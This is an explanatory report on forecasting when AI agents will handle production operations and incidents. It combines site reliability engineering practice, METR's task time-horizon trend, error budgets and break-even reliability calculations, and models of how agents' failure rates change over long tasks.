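# Forecasting when AI will run production operations and handle incidents

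## What production operations involve and what a takeover would mean

Production operations is the work of running software that people are using: deploying new versions, monitoring the service's health, keeping enough computing capacity for the load, and restoring service when something breaks. Engineers call the live system "production" to distinguish it from the copies they use for development and testing. At Google and many companies that followed it, this work is done by site reliability engineers (SREs), software engineers who run services and write programs to automate that work. The *Introduction* to Google's SRE handbook lists an SRE team's responsibilities as the availability, speed and efficiency of a service, changes to it, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning.

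An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live service that needs a response. Engineers take turns being on call for incidents. The engineer on duty must start work within an agreed time, typically 5 minutes for a service with waiting users and 30 minutes for a less urgent one, according to Google's *Being On-Call*. Several companies now build AI agents for this work. An agent is an AI model with tools for inspecting a system and, if the operator permits, changing it. Forecasts about these agents concern when operators will trust them enough to leave them in charge. "Taking over" here means that the operator hands the job to the AI, not that the AI seizes control.

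### One incident, from alert to review

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at an online shop edits a configuration file one evening and changes the number of database connections the checkout service can keep open from 200 to 20. An automatic deployment puts the change live at 2:40 a.m. By 3 a.m., a checkout that used to take one second takes twelve.

Monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer when the response time exceeds a threshold. Under Google's handbook, alerts are only for problems that a human must act on at once. A problem that can wait a few days becomes a ticket, and everything else goes into a log that people read only when they have a reason to. The engineer then does triage, which means judging how bad the problem is and whom it affects. In this case, customers can still browse and most payments still go through, but many people are abandoning their baskets, so the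 engineer starts working on the problem immediately.

Diagnosis means finding which component failed and why. Engineers use three kinds of data, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate. Logs are timestamped messages from services. A trace records a single request's path through the services that handle it. At the shop, the metrics show that the slowdown began at 2:41. In a trace of one slow checkout, the request spends eleven of its twelve seconds waiting for a database connection, although the database is nearly idle. A sensible next step is to look for whatever changed last, since Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure is ten years old, and a completely rewritten edition of the book has since appeared. The deployment record lists one change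 from that night.

The engineer now restores the previous version, which is called a rollback, and within minutes checkout is fast again. A rollback is a mitigation, meaning that it restores service whether or not it removes the cause. In this case the faulty file is still in the shop's code repository, and the next routine deployment will put it live again. Someone has to correct the file and perhaps add an automatic check that rejects absurd values. Someone then has to verify the recovery, which has to wait for the morning's load because traffic at 3:30 a.m. is too light. Finally, the engineer writes a review, or postmortem, which by Google's standard explains in detail what happened, identifies all the root causes and assigns work to prevent a repeat. Google puts the total work for an average incident, including the review and the follow-up fixes, at six hours.

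Responders often take these stages out of order. For a major outage, Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises responders to ignore the instinct to look for the cause and first make the system work as well as it can, for instance by diverting traffic from a broken cluster. Service can therefore return long before anyone understands the failure. In a 2017 case from Google's *Incident Response*, a bug made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than expected, until the traffic hit a limit and the speakers answered commands with errors. The responders stopped the harm to users three times, mainly by raising the limit, but they could not keep the problem from returning until they found the bug. An evaluation that scored an agent only on restoring service would have counted three successes in this incident.

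The shop's incident is also an easy one, with a single cause and a change that can easily be undone. Google had a harder one with its managed version of Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a cluster of machines and restarts those that fail. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Forty-one people joined the chat channel, and six teams sent on-call engineers. About three hours in, the engineers traced the failure to a corrupt software image and blamed an outside supplier. They spent much of the next two hours rebuilding software to avoid that supplier before one of them discovered that the bad copy was in Google's own European storage. A forecast about "incidents" covers both this failure and the shop's mistyped number.

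### Scripts and agents

Software has long handled some failures without human help. Kubernetes replaces failed copies of a program and steers traffic away from unhealthy ones. Google automated a harder task for its advertising database, according to its chapter on automation. When the database's main copy went down, staff had to move the work to a standby, which took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2009 the team finished a program named Decider that completed the move in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, and after that the outage of a single database task no longer paged a human.

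A script of this kind applies a remedy chosen in advance whenever it detects a pattern defined in advance. It goes wrong when the pattern means something else. Google once configured a large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automatic process written on the assumption that an unused first disk meant an empty machine wiped all the data, though Google had other copies. At the shop, a script that restarts slow services would clear the queue of waiting customers, but the queue would return a minute later.

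Birol Yildiz, whose company ilert sells an AI agent for incidents, describes an agent in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) as a language model that runs in a reasoning loop and decides for itself how to solve a problem. He would not use the term for a workflow that checks e-mail every hour and drafts replies. On the podcast DevOps Paradox, he said the new ability is diagnosing a cause for which nobody had written a rule. ilert wants its agent to finish a diagnosis within four minutes, about the time a woken engineer needs to answer the phone and reach a laptop. Yildiz estimates that diagnosis by hand takes 10 to 45 minutes. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because his estimate comes from experience and conversations with customers, and some of the agent's runs take ten minutes. ilert also has no good measure of how often the agent is right,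 because customers seldom press the button that would record it.

Agents don't have to replace the scripts. *AI in SRE*, by Google engineers Malesevic and Heiser, lists as a design principle that automation which already works can stay. A useful forecast counts only the failures that would otherwise have needed a person. If every crashed program that restarts by itself counts as an incident, then software already resolved most incidents years ago.

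### A ladder of autonomy

Darin Pope, co-host of DevOps Paradox, set out five degrees of delegation in its 25 November 2026 episode, *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* Google's scale, in *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, matches Pope's only roughly. It grades autonomy from L0 to L4 by how much of the monitoring, investigating, approving and acting is left to software, and the final grade is for systems that can direct a response of several steps.

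| Pope's rung | At the shop | Nearest Google level |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a human | The phone rings at 3 a.m. | L0 |
| Restart or roll back on a known pattern | A script reverses any deployment that slows checkout | None: it acts alone, as at L3, but investigates nothing |
| Investigate and report a probable cause | The engineer wakes to a message about the connection limit | L1 |
| Propose a fix for a human to approve | The corrected file is ready and needs one click | L2 |
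| Fix and ship with no human involved | The engineer reads about it at breakfast | L3 for specified cases, L4 for unfamiliar ones |

The rollback script is hard to place on this ladder. It can do less than an agent that investigates, but it has more freedom because it changes the live system without asking. A ladder like this mixes what software can do with what its operator lets it do. Google's account of the obstacles to each step partly separates the two. Moving from L2 to L3 is largely a matter of trust, because an agent must show high precision within strict safety controls before engineers will give up their right of approval. Moving from L3 to L4 requires more ability, such as trying a different remedy when the first one fails and following the incident through until the service is stable.

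Pope doubts that the last rung is possible in the next few years. He gives the example of a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent can stop the crashes by adding a line that checks for the value, but then nobody asks why it was missing. His guest, Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the incident software company OneUptime, holds nearly the same view of the last rung for now. He would put an agent on call today, which he would not have done six months earlier, but he thinks production still needs a human. In the arrangement he describes, the agent investigates, prepares a fix and then wakes someone to approve it.

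### Three events behind one date

"AI will take over on-call by 2029" could mean at least three things: an agent does the work successfully in tests (test ability), some operators let it act alone on some incidents (first delegation), or most incidents are resolved with no human on call (unattended operation).

Google has reached first delegation but not unattended operation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that its agent, AI Operator, carries out mitigations by itself for minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's SRE teams, said in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* that he still wanted a human in the loop for mitigation. Asked what he would like to see in 2028, he expected engineers to still be on call, but "a lot less".

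The history of scripts suggests how long the gap can last. Decider began handling one class of failure without humans in 2009, and Google still keeps engineers on call in 2026. The parallel is imperfect because agents may quickly learn to handle unfamiliar failures, which scripts never did. Still, an announcement that a company lets an agent act alone is poor evidence that its on-call rota will soon disappear.

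The on-call rota is also hard to shrink because incidents are unpredictable. Even if an agent resolves nine incidents in ten, someone must be reachable at all hours for the tenth. Google estimates that a single-site team needs at least eight engineers to keep two on duty around the clock. That minimum is based on the number of hours in a week and a limit on how many of them each engineer can cover, so having fewer incidents does not reduce it.

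A simple model connects ability with use:

*date of deployment = date of sufficient ability + deployment lag*

The deployment lag is the time between an agent being able to do a task and operators letting it do the task alone. The ability required depends on how often the service can tolerate a failure. Both the lag and the required ability vary with the kind of incident, and this variation alone can put the three events in different years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad changes make up 45% of the shop's incidents, overloads 35% and damaged data 20%. Agents can handle bad changes from 2026, and the shop waits one year before letting them. They can handle overloads from 2027, and the shop waits two years. They can handle damaged data, where a wrong move can destroy customers' orders, from 2029, and the shop waits four years. First delegation then happens in 2027. From 2029 agents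 settle 80% of incidents, but the engineer stays on call until 2033. A forecaster could give any of these years as the date of the takeover and still be right about the technology.

The deployment date is also less certain than either the date of sufficient ability or the lag that follows it. If sufficient ability arrives between 2027 and 2029, and the lag is one to four years, deployment can come as early as 2028 or as late as 2033. The two are not independent, because using AI in a limited role can bring forward the date at which it is able to do more. At Google, for example, when an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a record of what the engineer did, and the engineer's corrections become reference answers for testing and improving the agents. The lag can even be negative, because an operator can hand over the job before the agent is good enough to do it.

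## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Many forecasters estimate when AI will be capable enough for this work by starting from a trend measured by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR tests AI models on software tasks and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. If the trend continues at the same rate, it gives a date by which models will be able to complete tasks of a given length. The trend has already passed the length of a typical incident.

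### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they worked on the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no usable timing. METR then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and used software to score the results.

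Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length for a person, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR fits for each model. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. How steeply success falls with length depends on *β*, which averages roughly 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* Each doubling of length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

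A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fixes certain kinds of failure, an operator can hand over those kinds and keep the others, provided the operator can tell them apart in advance.

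The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points fall close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. A forecaster who extends the line gets a date *T* for any target length *H*:

*T = T₀ + D × log₂(H / h₀)*

*T₀* is a date on which the longest horizon was *h₀*, and *D* is the doubling time. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years if each doubling takes seven months.

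### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper's revised estimate of the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues used it to project that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

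Later measurements showed faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at the end of 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

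METR's update of 20 November 2026 added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, which would bring the one-month horizon forward to about September 2027.

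Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works well when software can check the answer and poorly when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

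Operations gives an agent both quick and slow feedback. The agent can confirm within minutes that a rollback has made a service fast again, but it may need hours or days to learn whether the repair will last.

### The length of an incident

To apply the formula to operations, a forecaster needs the length of an incident in human labour. Companies more often record the clock time from alert to recovery, which can be much longer or shorter than the labour. At the shop, the engineer spends a few minutes on the rollback and then waits until morning to verify it. Google's Kubernetes outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, but the labour would have come to 273 hours if all 41 people in the chat channel had worked throughout. Neither figure is the outage's length in METR's sense, because METR asks how long one person would need and does not add up work that many people can do in parallel.

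A few figures do describe labour. Google averages six hours of work per incident, including follow-up. Birol Yildiz puts a diagnosis at 10 to 45 minutes, and Google's staff used to need 30 to 90 minutes to move a database to its standby. These are averages and estimates from practice, not controlled timings like METR's, but they all indicate that most of the work consists of tasks that take minutes or hours.

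The 50% horizon of leading models passed 45 minutes in early 2025 and 90 minutes that spring. It passed six hours between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the winter of 2025–26. A naive reading of the trend therefore implies that AI would take over incidents by February 2026. Requiring a higher success rate does not correct this prediction. If the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now about five and a half hours, nearly the length of Google's average incident.

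Yet Google still keeps engineers on call. Deployment lag could be part of the reason, since the trend estimates when AI will be able to do a task, not when companies will use it. Lag is unlikely to be the only reason, because Google says full autonomy also requires more capable AI. So task length is not the main obstacle, and forecasters who wait for the horizon to reach a week or a month before predicting that AI will take over operations are relying on the wrong measure.

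In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, warned in general terms that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to resolve.

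### From software tasks to live systems

On-call engineers usually know the service they are fixing. The people METR timed did not know the code they were given, so METR compares them to new hires or outside contractors. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this unfamiliarity on a small set of fixes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for incidents, Google's six hours of work by insiders would take contractors 30 to 108 hours, which is beyond the current horizon. At the current pace, the horizon would reach 108 hours in mid-2027. A 45-minute diagnosis would take contractors at most 13.5 hours, which is within the current horizon. The ratio may be smaller for an agent that can search past incident records, which outside contractors usually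 cannot do.

Live systems are also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. An incident would score high on several of these measures, since traffic shifts and colleagues deploy new code while the engineer is still investigating. However, models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness will delay AI's ability to handle incidents rather than prevent it.

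In July 2025, METR used nine existing benchmarks to test whether the trend holds outside its own tasks. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

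None of the nine benchmarks covered operations, so a forecaster has to judge which one it most resembles. Operations work resembles programming in that agents can read logs and run commands as text. They would have more trouble with tools built for people, such as dashboards of graphs. In one benchmark of screen use, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. Self-driving is a less encouraging comparison. Like an on-call engineer, a driver has to keep a continuous process safe in conditions nobody chose for a test.

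The method also assumes that the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI, which is not always true. On benchmarks of video understanding, METR found that longer videos were barely harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's own tasks using a flexible curve, and found that even there, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of Yildiz's range for a diagnosis falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a person takes is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

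Incidents add another difficulty, because responders can spend much of the time on a wrong theory. In the Kubernetes outage, an agent might have finished early if it happened to check Google's own storage first, or never finished if it shared the engineers' mistaken theory.

Evidence from real work points to a large gap between tests and practice. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives success rates for OpenAI's internal agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). On METR's curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about 87% of three-hour tasks. The two figures may come from different models, but it is hard to explain the whole difference that way. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks, which resemble the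 monitoring half of operations, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall on real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them topped its index of AI capabilities.

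### Why the slope is sturdier than the horizon

Defenders of the method can accept most of this. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he saw the purpose of the work as estimating the slope of the trend. If METR's tasks are all too easy by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the slope stays the same.

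ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts a predicted date by about four months, and a tenfold error shifts it by a year.

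The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the delay if AI's software skills transfer poorly to operations. If horizons in operations are 50 times shorter than in software, the current horizon would be 32 minutes. The factor of 50 comes from METR's results on computer use, because nobody has measured the gap for operations. The table gives the year in which the operations horizon would reach the length of Google's average incident, taken as either six hours or the 108 hours that an outsider might need.

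| Operations horizon in November 2026 | Length of incident | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (same as software) | 6 hours | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| 27 hours | 108 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 32 minutes (50 times shorter) | 6 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 32 minutes | 108 hours | 2029 | 2031 | 2039 |

Even the most pessimistic starting point delays the date only to 2029 at the fastest growth rate, but to 2039 at the pace of self-driving. The assumed growth rate therefore matters more than the quality of any single measurement, and METR's tests establish that rate only for software.

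Even there, the slope has not been constant. *Time Horizon 1.1* changed the set of tasks, which was enough to cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Kwa relayed a colleague's concern that errors in those estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

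Growth could also speed up. Kwa finds it plausible that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on task length, and steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon. Such acceleration would strongly affect long-range forecasts. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite within three years. Kwa notes that in a well-known model from the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

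The same assumption makes little difference to the forecast for incidents. Going from 32 minutes to six hours takes about three and a half doublings, and shortening each doubling time by 10% reduces the wait from twelve and a half months to eleven.

Slower growth in horizons on real work would matter much more, and there is some evidence of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay forecasts by about a year and a half at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied.

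Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a different index. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower success rates at every task length. But if Naam is right about the slope, the dates in the right-hand columns of the table are the better guide for operations. Even those dates assume an agent that fails half the time, and METR has far too few tasks to estimate a horizon at 99% success.

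## How reliable an agent must be, and how far the data can show it

The reliability an operator should demand from an agent depends on how much downtime is acceptable and how much damage a wrong action can do. An agent that fails half the time could already be worth using on some incidents, while one that fails once in a hundred times would be too dangerous for others. An operator can calculate the required reliability from a few figures, but it is much harder to find out whether an agent meets it.

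### How much failure a service can afford

Most operators set an availability target below 100%, such as 99.9%, because preventing the last few failures costs a great deal and customers barely notice the difference. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the service can have in a given period and still meet its target. Over 30 days, a 99.9% target ("three nines") allows 43.2 minutes of failure, as Google's *Availability Table* shows, and a 99.99% target ("four nines") allows 4.3 minutes. Each extra nine cuts the permitted failure time to a tenth.

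These figures are based on total outages. A large service is seldom down everywhere at once, and Google's *Embracing Risk* says that time-based measures are usually not meaningful for the company's own global services. An operator can count failed requests instead. A fault that makes half of all requests fail for 30 minutes then uses as much of the budget as a 15-minute total outage.

A 99.99% availability target allows less than five minutes of total downtime a month, and an on-call engineer at Google typically has five minutes just to start work. To meet that target, software has to end a total outage before a person can start working on it.

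Speed also matters at 99.9%. Suppose the shop has four total outages a month and an engineer needs 30 minutes to end each one. That adds up to 120 minutes of downtime, nearly three times the 43-minute budget. An agent that ended each outage in five minutes would use 20 minutes and leave 23 for its own mistakes. If each mistake added two hours of downtime, the shop could stay within budget with one mistake about every five months, or one in every 21 incidents, so the agent would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

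### What a wrong action costs

The shop might accept a lower standard, which is that the agent costs it no more downtime than its engineers do. Suppose an incident costs *h* minutes of service when a person handles it and *a* minutes when the agent handles it successfully, and a failed action by the agent costs *F* minutes more. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, an incident costs *a + (1 − p) × F* minutes on average. The agent breaks even with the engineers when

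*p ≥ 1 − (h − a) / F*

At the shop, *h* is 30 minutes and *a* is 5. If the agent reverses the wrong deployment and the staff need two extra hours to sort out the versions, *F* is 120 and the agent must succeed 79% of the time. If it spreads a bad setting that takes 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) to undo, the requirement is 97.5%. If it deletes the order database and the shop is closed for a week, *F* is about 10,000 and the requirement is 99.75%.

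Some failures do no damage. If the agent tries a rollback, sees no improvement within five minutes and wakes the engineer, the engineer spends the same 30 minutes the incident would have taken anyway. The failed attempt adds only a five-minute delay, so the agent breaks even at a success rate of 17%. Operators can therefore delegate reversible actions much earlier than destructive ones, provided that someone or something notices when an action has failed. Thomas Kwa makes a similar distinction in his January note for METR, where he writes that some tasks that depend on reliability and are hard to verify are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

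Operators can also reduce *F*. The shop could let the agent apply a risky change to 1% of customers first, wait ten minutes, and continue only if nothing breaks. This reduces the worst case from the equivalent of 10,000 minutes to 100. The agent takes 15 minutes instead of five, but the success rate it needs falls from 99.75% to 85%.

The comparison should also include human mistakes. METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. If the shop's engineers made the 10,000-minute mistake once in 200 incidents, their average per incident would rise from 30 minutes to 80, and the agent would need 99.25% reliability.

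The break-even rule is too lenient for destructive actions because it compares only averages. Under the rule, saving 25 minutes on every incident makes up for a week's closure once in 400 incidents. With four incidents a month, the shop would expect to close for a week about once every eight years. An owner whose business could not survive that closure would reject the trade.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

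METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%. To estimate a 99% horizon, a forecaster has to assume a curve for how success declines as tasks get longer.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. It assumes a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next unit of task length, given that it has not failed yet. An agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does, and its half-life is its 50% horizon *H*. The longest task it completes with probability *p* is

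*t = H × log₂(1/p)*

Ord's explanation is that an agent has to get through every step of a long task, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that each further nine would take another two years. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, each would take one year.

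Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It has an extra parameter, *k*, which lets the hazard rate change during the task:

*t = H × (−ln p / ln 2)^(1/k)*

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula gives the same result as Ord's first one. The hazard rises over time when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. Compared with a constant-hazard agent that has the same 50% horizon, an agent with *k* below 1 does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones, so its 99% horizon is shorter.

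METR's own curve, the log-logistic, gives another answer. Its formula is *t = H × (1/p − 1)^(ln 2 / β)*, with *β* defined as before. The table applies all three curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Its last column assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and that each curve keeps its shape.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Time until the 99% horizon reaches one hour |
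|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 5 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 33 seconds | 10 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 2 seconds | 20 months |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80% success and 17 times the shortest at 99%. On one curve, agents reach 99% reliability on one-hour tasks in April 2027. On another, they reach it in July 2028, although both curves start from the same measurement and grow at the same rate. These dates show how much the choice of curve matters and should not be used as forecasts. The values of *k* and *β* come from earlier models and tasks than the 27-hour horizon does, and none of these figures comes from operations.

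Some evidence supports keeping the shapes fixed. Ord notes that *k* changed little as models improved, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If the shapes do stay fixed, the Weibull date falls about four doublings after the constant-hazard date, whatever the length of the task. Four doublings take 15 months at the current pace, more than two years if horizons double every seven months, and almost seven years at the pace of self-driving.

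By the same arithmetic, agents could become reliable enough for reversible actions years before destructive ones. On METR's curve, the horizon at 99.75% success is nearly eight doublings shorter than the horizon at 79%. If a reversible action and a destructive one take a person equally long, an agent would become reliable enough for the destructive one about 28 months later, or four and a half years later if the horizon doubles every seven months.

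Small changes in the parameters also have large effects. Raising *k* from 0.6 to 0.9, the top of the range Hamilton found for leading models, lengthens the Weibull's 99% horizon from 84 seconds to 15 minutes. Raising *β* from 0.6 to 0.8 lengthens the log-logistic's from 8 minutes to 30. Ord wrote that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's and that the data do not show which to favour. The ratio in the table is about a sixth because it uses METR's average value of *β*. With *β* at 0.8, it would be close to Ord's.

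Applying the Weibull formula to people gives a reason to distrust its extreme values. Ord puts *k* for humans at about 0.37, and the people METR tested succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. The formula would then put their 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second, yet people reliably do many things that take longer. Kwa notes that the people METR tested often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the human curve partly measures something other than ability. Broken tasks and stray errors could distort the curves for AI models in the same way.

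### Whether agents fail early or late

If the hazard falls during a task, an engineer could check the agent's first diagnosis and then let it finish alone. If the hazard rises, it would be safer to divide the response into short stages and verify each one. METR's curve may be evidence of a falling hazard, but it could also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. For example, if half of all incidents are easy and half are hard, the agent's hazard could be constant on each kind but higher on the hard ones. As incidents get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. The average success rate then declines ever more slowly, just as it would if the hazard fell during each incident.

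Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve as shallow as METR's average one. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit still gave a *k* of 0.53, which would suggest that the hazard falls even more steeply than Hamilton found.

Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all attempts at tasks of a certain length. It will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of the tasks if they are equally hard, but on half of them if it always solves half and never solves the rest. Zhao used repeated attempts to correct METR's results for differences in difficulty and found no evidence that the hazard falls. The corrected results suggested a rising hazard for several leading models, but that finding is fragile. It disappeared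 for all ten leading models in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The correction also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. An open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger gap on longer chains. The largest single cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

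When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short chain. This suggests giving an agent a long incident in stages, with a verified result at the end of each stage. Arithmetic by two small models is weak evidence about operations, but it shows that a forecaster cannot assume a long incident is equivalent to several short ones in a row.

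Other work reports that agents fail faster than a constant hazard predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where a constant hazard would imply 33%. The average over all ten models, however, fell less than a constant hazard would imply, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. This is partly because averaging strong and weak models makes the decline look slower, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

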